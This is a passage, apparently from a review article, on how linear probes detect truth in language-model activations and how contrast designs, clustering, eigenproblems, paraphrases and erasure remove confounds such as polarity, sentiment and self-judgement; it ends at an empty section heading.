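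Whether a probe succeeds depends on what it is meant to detect. In one dataset in that study, the prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true statement counts as a lie because it violates what the user expects. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score 0 and a probe for compliance should score 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so they did not clearly track either truth or compliance. A probe trained on all the study's data, including this set, did well on every part of it, so it must rank false statements above true ones after that prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues would count that as a failure.

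## Contrast designs that cancel unwanted features

Subtracting one text's activation from another's cancels whatever the two texts have in common. Averaging over a balanced set of texts cancels whatever is uncorrelated with truth in that set. Suppose an activation contains a truth term τ·t and a term g·v for some other feature, where τ and g are each +1 for half the texts and −1 for the rest. The difference in means between true and false texts is then

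2t + 2r·v

where r is the correlation between τ and g. Balancing the data makes r zero. Pairing texts that have the same g removes v from every single difference, which is what label-free methods need.

### Four versions of one claim

A claim about a city can be affirmative or negated, and can name the correct country or an incorrect one. Each activation is then a sum of four vectors: μ for the topic average, t_G for truth, d for polarity, and t_P for whether the claim would be true with any "not" removed.

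| Statement | Truth | Claim without "not" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | true | true | μ + t_G + d + t_P |
| "Paris is in Japan." | false | false | μ − t_G + d − t_P |
| "Paris is not in France." | false | true | μ − t_G − d + t_P |
| "Paris is not in Japan." | true | false | μ + t_G − d − t_P |

These statements form six pairs. Subtraction always removes μ, but it leaves two of the other three vectors:

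| Pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| "in France" minus "in Japan" | 2t_G + 2t_P |
| "not in Japan" minus "not in France" | 2t_G − 2t_P |
| "in France" minus "not in France" | 2t_G + 2d |
| "not in Japan" minus "in Japan" | 2t_G − 2d |
| "in France" minus "not in Japan" | 2t_P + 2d |
| "not in France" minus "in Japan" | 2t_P − 2d |

So no single pair isolates truth. Adding the two true statements and subtracting the two false ones gives 4t_G.

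The sum also cancels features that nobody has named, as long as they depend only on the country or only on "not". For example, it cancels any representation of how often "Japan" appears in print or how closely Paris is associated with France. Text probability mostly cancels too, because adding "not" reversed its correlation with truth in LLaMA-2-70B. The sum does not cancel features that follow truth in both polarities. Common belief is one example, since most people believe both true statements about Paris and neither of the false ones.

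Any four averages can be written as a sum of four vectors like these, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model uses them. The direction has to be tested on individual statements. *Social Priors* reports that t_G in Qwen3-32B has an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and on negated ones separately. The same sum would work less well in the early layers where Poulis and colleagues found t_P dominant, because the vector it isolates would be weak there and the noise proportionally larger.

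Subtraction fully cancels shared words only if the activation comes from a token that both texts share. Vicidomini compared true and false sentences with and without a final full stop. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and the average AUROC over six models was 0.534 before the models had computed anything. Truth also looked more one-dimensional than it was, because a full linear probe outperformed a single direction by an average of only 0.016, compared with 0.094 when the sentences ended in a full stop.

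### Crossing correctness with self-judgement

The same arithmetic works for any feature that a researcher can separate from truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) applied it to self-judgement, which is whether a model says "Yes" when asked if its own answer was correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so an ordinary comparison of correct and wrong answers mixes correctness with self-judgement.

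Write o for correctness and e for endorsement, each +1 or −1, and suppose that the activation at the end of the answer is

o·v_O + e·v_E + o·e·v_I

Subtracting wrong, rejected answers from correct, endorsed ones gives 2v_O + 2v_E. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones within the endorsed group and within the rejected group, then averaging the two differences, gives 2v_O, because v_E and the interaction v_I cancel.

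Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models with up to 14 billion parameters, and kept questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly. Correctness and self-judgement conflicted when the model rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one. Lu fitted directions on one subject (maths or film actors) and tested them on these conflicting cases in the other. The ordinary difference-in-means direction followed self-judgement in all eight comparisons. The balanced direction for self-judgement also transferred, but the balanced direction for correctness had an AUROC below 0.5 in every comparison.

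Cancelling a confound in one domain therefore didn't produce a truth direction for another. The vector v_O for maths may partly overlap with v_E for films, and any overlap would make v_O less accurate on these cases. Recording self-judgement as yes or no may also be too coarse. If a model endorses its correct answers more confidently than its wrong ones, balancing the yes-or-no labels won't fully remove confidence from v_O. A correct answer that the model rejects could also be a lucky guess, so the model may have no information about its correctness for a probe to detect.

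### Cluster normalisation

The four-version design requires a researcher to know which feature to vary. Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues developed for contrast pairs, tries to find the distracting features from the activations themselves:

1. Record the activation at the last token of both members of every pair.
2. Average the two members of each pair.
3. Group similar averages with a clustering algorithm.
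4. Within each cluster, normalise the texts with each answer word separately, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
5. Train CCS or find the top principal component on the result.

We can see why this works from the earlier form of a pair, q + a + s·t + h·u and q − a − s·t − h·u. Here a represents the answer word, s·t represents truth, and h·u represents an interaction between the answer word and a property h, in this case whether the prompt ends in "Banana".

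The average of the two members is q, which does not contain t but does contain "Banana", because the word is the same in both members. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", then h is constant within each cluster, and the interaction becomes part of the cluster's mean. In the "Banana" cluster, subtracting the mean q̄ + a + u from the first member leaves (q − q̄) + s·t.

Laurito and colleagues repeated the random-word and stated-opinion experiments on film reviews with Mistral-7B, using 50 probes per setting. They also asked the model to judge statements about common misconceptions under three prompts: a plain one, one with instructions to interpret claims literally, and one that presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. They tested the clustered probes on data with ordinary normalisation, because a useful probe should work on texts that belong to none of the training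 clusters.

| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal component | Principal component with clusters | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Misconceptions, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Misconceptions, literal prompt | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Misconceptions, Professor Smith | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

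Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy on random words but did not correct for the choice of prompt. Every text in a dataset has the same prompt, so clustering cannot separate its effect. The gain on stated opinions was less consistent. The principal component hardly improved, and clustering made the results worse in Phi-2, one of the other models.

The distractions were also weaker than those Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With ordinary normalisation, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B fell to chance on the reviews when the prompt included Alice's opinion, but only a few followed that opinion. In other models, the opinion often distracted the probes, but less strongly. The experiment in which Alice avoids naming companies did not replicate in any of three models. On company passages, Mistral-7B's own accuracy fell from 96% to 39% when the examples showed Alice's habit, while the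 top principal component of its activations still identified the topic perfectly. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B.

Clustering can fail on a graded feature, such as how enthusiastic a review is, because the feature may form no clusters. Even splitting a normally distributed feature at its mean would leave 36% of its variance within the two halves. The method also leaves interactions between the distracting feature and truth in place, because it removes only interactions with the answer word.

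More seriously, clustering could remove the truth signal itself. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer, but the tone of a film review is the same in both members and determines which answer is right. If the algorithm put favourable and unfavourable reviews in separate clusters, s would be constant within each and normalisation would delete s·t. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say that it seems to hold in practice. Small clusters pose a milder version of this risk. Laurito and colleagues set the minimum size at five pairs, and if both answers are equally likely, one in 16 clusters of that size will have the same right answer for every pair.

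### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem change the objective instead of the data. X and Y are again the projections of a pair's two members onto a direction. The top principal component maximises E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]. The squared terms are large for any direction along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not X and Y are opposite. One version of the eigenproblem drops these terms and maximises −2E[XY]. The other divides by their sum and maximises −2E[XY] / (E[X²] + E[Y²]).

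Suppose that X and Y vary independently along one direction, each with a variance of 5, while along the truth direction one is always +1 and the other −1, in either order. The first direction scores higher under the principal component method, by 10 to 4. The truth direction scores higher under both versions of the eigenproblem, by 2 to 0 in the first and 1 to 0 in the second. This seems to happen in Llama-2-7b, where the top principal component was 51% accurate at the full stop after a city statement and the eigenproblem was 99% accurate.

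The eigenproblem also doesn't depend on a random starting point, as CCS does, so its exact solution is always the same for the same data, apart from its sign. On one set of questions about logical entailment, CCS's accuracy at the full stop ranged from 48% to 94% over 30 starts, while the eigenproblem's was 89%. Where CCS was unstable, the eigenproblem's accuracy generally fell between CCS's worst and best results.

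A stable solution can still track the wrong feature. On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the exact solution was only 53% accurate when read at the answer. The method also yields further directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the members of a pair differ along it. One eigenvalue stood out for Amazon reviews and two for COPA. Schouten and Bloem looked at the texts with the most extreme scores on the first COPA direction and found that it tracked sentiment. In an example where a host serves dinner, "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

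Nobody had added sentiment to COPA as a distraction, so this confound occurred naturally and had not been named in advance. The result is some of the most direct evidence that sentiment can displace truth in a label-free search, although the interpretation rests on reading examples rather than on a separate measure of sentiment. The eigenvalues showed that the pairs differed in more than one way, but labels were needed to confirm that the second direction tracked truth better. If a confound matched truth in every pair, the eigenvalues would not reveal it, because the two would form a single direction with one eigenvalue that stands out, as in an ideal dataset.

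Schouten and Bloem then applied the method in Llama 2 to all six differences between the four versions of each city claim. Each of the vectors t_G, d and t_P appears in four of the six differences, and the mixed products cancel in the total. If the three vectors are at right angles and differ in length, the method should recover them. On cities held out of training, the first direction separated true from false statements, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements.

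The method guarantees that the three directions are orthogonal, because solutions to such an eigenproblem are always at right angles. More informatively, each direction lined up with a single recognisable feature. If the model's own vectors had been far from orthogonal, the solutions would have been mixtures of them.

This calculation uses no truth labels, but writing the four versions requires knowing which country is correct. Vicidomini makes the same distinction for pairs of true and false sentences. Constructing the pairs requires knowing the facts, but finding the direction requires knowing only that the two sentences in each pair differ in truth. One more bit of information determines which end of the direction corresponds to true. Pairs that attach "Yes" and "No" to a question can be written without knowing the answer.

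### The same answer in other words

Rewording a statement doesn't change its truth value, so a truth probe should give all paraphrases of a statement about the same score. EleutherAI, a research group, used this idea in a label-free method called VINC-S. It looks for a direction along which scores vary a lot between statements, have opposite signs for a statement and its negation, and vary little among paraphrases. An optional fourth term in the objective uses labels. The solution is again an eigenvector.

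EleutherAI tested the method on models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". It trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether they could identify the right answers to harder questions with Bob. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for a method based on the principal component. Requiring opposite scores under negation lowered the average. EleutherAI concluded that the paraphrase term might be slightly useful but called the empirical work "largely unsuccessful".

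Paraphrases are more useful for checking a finished probe. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the kind of questions used to find it. On reworded versions of held-out questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. Swapping individual words lowered it as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The direction evidently depended on how its training questions were phrased.

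*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better result, an AUROC of 0.926 for a probe trained on original answers and tested on paraphrased answers to new questions. Wording accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the relevant subspace. But the paraphrases only added an opening such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" to the same answer. They rule out a probe that detects the form of the opening words, but give little evidence about whether the probe depends on the answer's vocabulary.

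Even thorough rewording cancels only features that change with the wording. Agreement with an opinion, sentiment and common belief all survive it.

Paraphrases can cancel polarity if they are chosen to differ in it. For example, "Paris is not in Germany" and "Paris is outside Germany" are both true, but only the first contains "not". If the model treats the second as affirmative, their representations differ by 2d + 2t_P. For a false pair, such as "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is outside France", the difference is 2d − 2t_P. A direction that gives equal scores within both pairs therefore responds to neither polarity (d) nor the truth of the claim without "not" (t_P).

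### Erasing a known feature

If a researcher already has a direction for the confound, the simplest remedy is to project it out. With v̂ for a vector of length one along that direction, each activation a becomes

a′ = a − (v̂·a)·v̂

*LEACE* (2023) gives a more careful method, which uses labels for the unwanted feature. It makes the covariance between the activations and those labels zero while changing the activations as little as possible. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), the result is

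x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula centres the activations and rescales them to vary equally in every direction, uses P to keep only the part that correlates with the feature, undoes the rescaling, and subtracts the result from the original activations. Labels are needed only for fitting, so the formula can then be applied to new, unlabelled texts.

When the label of every text is available, as with answer words, *LEACE* gives a simpler formula that subtracts the prediction of a linear regression on the labels. For a label with two values, this gives both groups the same mean. Ordinary normalisation of contrast pairs therefore erases the answer word in the same way, apart from a constant shift and the rescaling.

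Erasing agreement also removes part of the truth signal when truth and agreement are correlated. If activations have two entries, τ for truth and 3g for agreement, and τ and g have correlation r, then erasing agreement sets the second entry to zero and turns the first into τ − r·g, whose variance is 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.5, 75% of the variance in the truth entry remains. At 0.9, 19% remains, and the true texts that agree, which are most of the true texts, score only 0.1 on that entry. At 1, none remains. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label. That label could be truth, but this requires truth labels and is impossible if truth and agreement always match, because the same covariance would have to be both zero and unchanged.

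Traces of the feature can also remain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a non-linear classifier may still recover it, and that groups with equal means can differ in AUROC. For instance, the scores 0, 0 and 3 have the same mean as 1, 1 and 1, but a random score from the second group is higher two times out of three.

Like normalisation, erasing polarity also misses the interaction between truth and polarity. The remaining t_P term is positive for true affirmative statements and negative for true negated ones, so polarity can still be read within true statements and within false ones. Erasing polarity separately in each of these two classes would remove both the polarity vector and t_P, but this again requires truth labels.

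Researchers also use erasure to find out what a truth direction contains. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, after the information about one type of truth, such as definitions or fictional facts, was erased, new probes for that type performed no better than chance. Probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own type but no longer transferred to some of the others. The erased subspace therefore contained some of the information that several types share.

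### A feature that always matches truth

None of these methods can separate truth from a feature that matches it in every text. Jayabahu illustrates this with a game in which a model is given a secret bit and should report it to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. On prompts from allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so subtraction preserves both, balancing is impossible, and erasing one erases the other.

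On prompts from rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.02 for the true bit has an AUROC of 0.98 for the prescribed answer. This result does not show that the model no longer represents the true bit.

The remedy is to add texts in which the two features differ, such as labelled prompts for rival explanations or the forced-opposite questions that von Klinski and colleagues used. Jayabahu notes that these texts rule out one rival explanation but do not identify a unique truth direction. Researchers must also think of that explanation before they can choose such texts.

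| Design | What it cancels | What it leaves | Needs truth labels? | Needs to know the confound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction within a "Yes"/"No" pair | whatever both texts share | the answer word and its interactions with the question | no | no |
| Normalisation by answer word | the constant trace of the answer word | its interactions with the question | no, but each answer must be right about half the time | no |
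| Crossing truth with another feature, as in the four versions | that feature and its interaction with truth | anything else that follows truth, and confounds in other domains | yes | yes |
| Cluster normalisation | interactions between the answer word and features that form clusters | graded features, features constant across the dataset, interactions with truth | no | no |
| Contrastive eigenproblem | directions along which pair members vary independently | other features that reverse within a pair | only to choose among the directions | no |
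| Equal scores across paraphrases | wording | sentiment, agreement, common belief | no | no, but someone must write suitable paraphrases |
| Erasure | the linear trace of one feature, and any truth correlated with it | interactions and non-linear traces | no, unless it has to protect truth | yes, with labels for it |
| Added texts in which truth and the confound conflict | a confound that matches truth everywhere else | confounds that nobody has thought of | yes | yes |

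## How prominent truth is once these features are controlled

The claim that a language model has a truth direction can mean that a probe can decode truth from the model's activations, that truth is prominent enough for a label-free method to find it, or that the model uses the direction, so that moving an activation along it changes the model's answers.

Whether a probe can decode truth, how much variance truth explains, and whether truth affects the model's answers are separate questions. Suppose truth shifts one entry of an activation by +1 or −1 with almost no noise, while the topic varies another entry with a standard deviation of 10. A probe trained on labelled statements can then separate true from false perfectly, even though truth accounts for about 1% of the variance and the top principal component follows the topic. Later layers might also not use the truth entry, in which case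 changing it would not affect the answers.

A probe's accuracy on new kinds of text is evidence about whether truth can be decoded from a model's activations. The success of label-free methods is evidence about how prominent truth is in those activations, and interventions on them are evidence about whether the model uses it. Most published experiments concern decoding.

### Decoding truth across datasets

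Bao and colleagues checked whether their probes were creating the separation they reported by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and training four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On held-out statements, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the model's trained weights, so the separation comes from what the model learned.

It is less clear that one direction works for different kinds of text. Only the most capable model in the study passed the negation test on all six topics. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single claims transferred to pairs of claims joined by "and", but on some topics they transferred less well to pairs joined by "or". Each claim in these pairs also appeared on its own in the training data, so this tests whether the probes handle the logic, not new facts.

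Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported the most optimistic early result in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, where it was 82% accurate. On eight other datasets it averaged 54%, below the 63% achieved by asking the model whether an answer was correct. They then collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks, and kept sentence completion, short factual questions and summarisation for testing. Training on the other tasks raised accuracy on these three to about 70%. The variety of datasets mattered more than their size, and ten examples from each were enough for good results.

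This shows that varied training data removes some dataset-specific features, but it is weaker evidence for a single truth direction. The probe combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers, so its "hyperplane" lies in a larger space than the activations of one layer. GPT-4 also wrote the wrong answers for many datasets that lacked them, so a probe could partly detect the style of machine-written text.

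### Do different tasks share a direction?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, which included general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. But the directions for two general-knowledge datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them.

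Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that seventh task. The best weighted sum of the six tasks' directions also fell short, even though they chose the weights using labels from the seventh task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports similarly low overlap between directions from school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, with no cosine similarity above 0.31 in any of five models.

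"Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these results. Activations in Qwen 2.5 7B have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. A value of 0.3 is therefore much larger than expected by chance.

Ordinary cosine similarity also gives equal weight to dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* corrects for this with the covariance Σ of the test activations:

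cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8. If the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, the corrected similarity is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83. Probes along these directions give similar scores because nearly all the variation is in the first entry, where they agree.

The corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A high figure is expected, because the corrected similarity is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test texts, and a probe whose scores closely match those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. Still, the result means that a low ordinary cosine similarity is poor evidence against a shared direction.

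In the same study, researchers looked for general directions by training a probe on all the domains together, removing the direction it found from the activations, and repeating. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical claims and 100% accurate on a set about insider trading, with the other domains in between. After the researchers removed the shared directions, probes for individual domains still worked on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

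A direction can work on every training domain without representing anything the domains have in common. If five kinds of truth had five directions at right angles, the sum of the five would classify all of them. Azizian and colleagues found that training on all seven of their datasets gave about the same accuracy as adding up the seven separate probes, as one would expect if the jointly trained direction were such a sum. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides better evidence for a shared feature, because probes trained on only one of its five basic types of truth, such as definitions or fictional facts, worked well on the other four.

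The studies also differ in whether they probe for the truth of simple statements or the correctness of the model's own answers. A statement about Paris is true or false regardless of what the model outputs, and the model probably encodes which. Whether the model's own answer is correct depends on what information the model has, so a probe for correctness may detect confidence or the difficulty of the question instead. Confidence and difficulty could easily differ between arithmetic and biology, even if the model represented the truth of simple statements the same way in every domain.

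### Harder tasks and longer prompts

Poulis and colleagues varied difficulty while keeping the subject the same. Their easiest task was the usual statement about one city. Harder tasks required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. They also used equations with one, two or three operations.

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Lists of two can be checked without counting, since "exactly 2" means that both cities are in the country, and accuracy began to fall with lists of three.

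The harder statements were also longer, and the researchers did not measure whether the model could judge them correctly. Some of the decline may therefore have occurred because the model had not computed the answer by the last token, so a probe could not decode it.

Asking the model to judge correctness rotated the directions for simple facts and also made the directions for different tasks more alike. Probes trained on two-operation equations transferred poorly to simple facts, negations and conjunctions without such an instruction, but their average AUROC on those tasks was 0.96 when it was included.

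This improvement may have little to do with truth. When the model is asked whether a statement is correct, the right answer is "yes" for every true statement and "no" for every false one. The model prepares its answer at the last token, so a probe there could be detecting that answer. Asking whether a statement is *incorrect* would separate the two explanations, because the right answer for a true statement would then be "no".

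How well probes work also depends on where the falsehood appears. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) wrote short conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. In two models with 8 billion parameters, probes trained on plain statements worked well when the falsehood came at the end, but poorly when the conversation continued after it.

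Adding a closing request to check the conversation for lies greatly improved transfer from short conversations to long ones. A request to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the benefit therefore came from ending every prompt the same way, and the rest presumably came from directing the model back to the question of truth.

### Text probability as a rival

Controlling sentiment, affirmation, polarity and agreement still leaves text probability, which in some datasets is almost a substitute for truth. Marks and Tegmark measured its correlation with truth in LLaMA-2-70B. If the log probabilities of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, we can also estimate how accurate a classifier would be if it used nothing else. The last column assumes that more probable statements count as true, with the threshold halfway between the two averages:

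| Statements | Correlation with truth | Estimated accuracy from probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | 99.9% |
| Negated translations | −0.89 | 3% |

The signs reverse because the most probable way to continue "The city of Paris is not in" is still "France".

Marks and Tegmark trained probes to detect likely text, using 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. These probes accurately separated true from false Spanish translations, but failed where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. This failure shows that truth probes detect more than plausibility, although they could still rely partly on probability. Training truth probes on statements together with their negations reduces that reliance.

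### Does the model use the direction?

Marks and Tegmark added directions to a model's activations to test whether the model uses them. To locate the relevant activations, they first took the activations for a true statement, "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and inserted them one at a time while the model processed a false one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The activations at the end of the statement and its full stop had a large effect on whether the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE".

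They then added a truth direction at these positions while the model judged Spanish translations. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

effect = (D after adding the direction − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the first to 0.4, the effect is 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75. Subtracting the direction from true statements gives a corresponding score. The main results were:

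| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
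| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction found using facts about cities can therefore make a model treat false translations as true, which is good evidence that the model uses something the two datasets share. The CCS row suggests this also holds for a direction found without truth labels.

In the 70B model, the likely-text direction did more to change the answer from false to true than the direction from plain city statements, even though a probe along it classifies truth badly. The choice of test probably explains much of this, because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish translations. Making a statement look more probable should therefore have nearly the same effect as making it look true. Negated translations would be a better test, because the two directions should then push the answer in opposite ways.

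The comparison between methods is also uneven because the added vectors can differ in length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it moved the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe. For difference in means, the added vector is the full difference Δ between the averages, but for logistic regression it is only the projection of Δ onto the probe's direction. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with Δ, the added vector is 40% as long as Δ and moves the activation only 16% as far along Δ. This may explain some of the gap between 0.77 for difference in means and 0.13 for logistic regression.

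Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found a different ranking. They changed the activation just before the word that makes a statement true or false, for instance after "The city of Riga is in", and measured whether the correct word became more probable relative to a random one. On their standardised scale, difference in means had the weakest effect (0.155), and the direction from the classifier in *Truth is Universal* had a much stronger one (0.411). Their test has the model produce a fact, whereas Marks and Tegmark had the model judge a finished statement, so a direction could easily be useful for only one of these tasks.

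*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that general directions may be worse for steering than specific ones. On 1,024 factual questions in Llama-8B, directions from single domains raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while a general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore changed by only about 5% and 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that it also contains variation related to sycophancy.

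### One dimension or several

Affirmative and negated statements already require two directions. Two further lines of work suggest more, although both results have simpler explanations.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for sets of orthogonal directions that control how a model judges facts. A "truth cone" consists of every combination of these directions with weights of zero or more. The search favoured directions that made the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added, made it answer "No" to true ones when removed, and left its responses to unrelated instructions almost unchanged.

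In Qwen2.5-7B, random combinations of directions from a five-dimensional cone switched 100% of the answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the figure fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27% with five. Several directions can therefore control the answer, but a direction for assent would meet the search criteria as well as one for truth. When the researchers allowed any reply, the models occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein", so the effect is not tied to the English words. Asking the model to say "Yes" when a statement is false would help separate truth from assent.

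Yu and colleagues also report that only the first direction in each cone overlapped with the difference in means. In Gemma-2-9B, the other directions' cosine similarities with the difference in means were around 10⁻⁹, millions of times smaller than chance would produce in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The search procedure must have forced this orthogonality, so the lack of overlap is not evidence about the model.

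Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third category, "neither", using statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often classified these confidently as true or false. The researchers trained separate classifiers for true, false and neither on 16 models. They found that the directions for true and false were not exact opposites and concluded that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically.

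Such a result could arise even if truth and falsehood were symmetrical. Suppose one entry of the activation is +1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for those that are neither, and a second entry is +1 for familiar names and −1 for invented ones. The average activations are (1, 1) for true, (−1, 1) for false and (0, −1) for neither. Subtracting the average of the other two categories gives a direction of (1.5, 1) for true and (−1.5, 1) for false. Their cosine similarity is −0.38 because both directions also separate familiar names from invented ones. Statements about real but obscure places would be a useful control.

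### Why a model might encode truth

To show how predicting text could produce a truth direction, Ravfogel and colleagues trained their one-layer model on texts of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In a share ρ of the texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the first attribute is wrong, the model should therefore be less confident about the second. With very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reduces the prediction loss by

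H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

Knowing whether a text is correct provides 1 bit of information when half the texts are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the model learned to encode truth after about 7,500 batches of training, having memorised the facts within the first 1,000.

The mechanism works by cancellation. Write e(x) for the vector by which the model recognises a subject x, and u(y) for the vector by which it predicts an attribute y. After reading x and y, the model's activation contains

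−α₁e(x) + α₂e(x′) + β₁u(y′) − β₂u(y)

where x′ is the subject that y belongs to, y′ is the correct attribute of x, and all four coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, x′ = x and y′ = y, so the terms partly cancel. With every coefficient equal to 1, the squared length of this part is 0 for a true statement and 4 for a false one.

A linear probe cannot yet detect the difference, because it is in length rather than direction. But the model then divides the activation by its total length. Suppose the rest of the activation has a squared length of 5 and includes an entry that is always 1, and that the total squared length is 5 for true statements and 9 for false ones. After the division, that entry is 1/√5 = 0.45 for true statements and 1/√9 = 0.33 for false ones, which a linear probe can separate. The division also makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a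 true statement.

Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and do not expect large models to work exactly this way. Some behaviour of Llama-3-8B fits the idea. The correct final word of a statement was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, and adding a truth direction tended to raise its probability again. In a collection of news articles, events that annotators marked as certainly false appeared together about twice as often as chance predicts. However, such labels usually mark events that an article presents as not having happened, so this is only indirect evidence that false statements cluster.

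In this toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject in training. The mechanism therefore produces a direction for agreement with common text, which could represent widespread belief as easily as truth. The toy texts also contain no negation, so the model computes something closer to whether Paris and France belong together than to whether a sentence with "not" is true. This account thus explains t_P more directly than t_G.

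### Drift during a conversation

If a model encodes truth because doing so helps it predict what kind of text comes next, the encoding should respond to context. The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in the conversation about chakras is an extreme example. A simple affirmation feature cannot explain the reversal, because they had balanced the questions so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often.

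The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as factuality became readable, and persisted in later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Greater capability therefore seems to help with negation but not with this reversal. A conversation about consciousness had a similar effect whether the model had written its own side or the researchers replayed somebody else's.

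CCS, a label-free search method, was no more robust. It usually labelled the questions better than chance when there was no earlier conversation, but after a long conversation it was unreliable even on general science. Steering with the same direction could also have opposite effects on the answers at different points in a conversation.

These experiments show that a direction fitted in one context can fail in another, but not that truth has disappeared from the activations. A probe trained on labeled statements from the conversation might still find truth along a different direction.

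### Label-free recovery with all four features controlled

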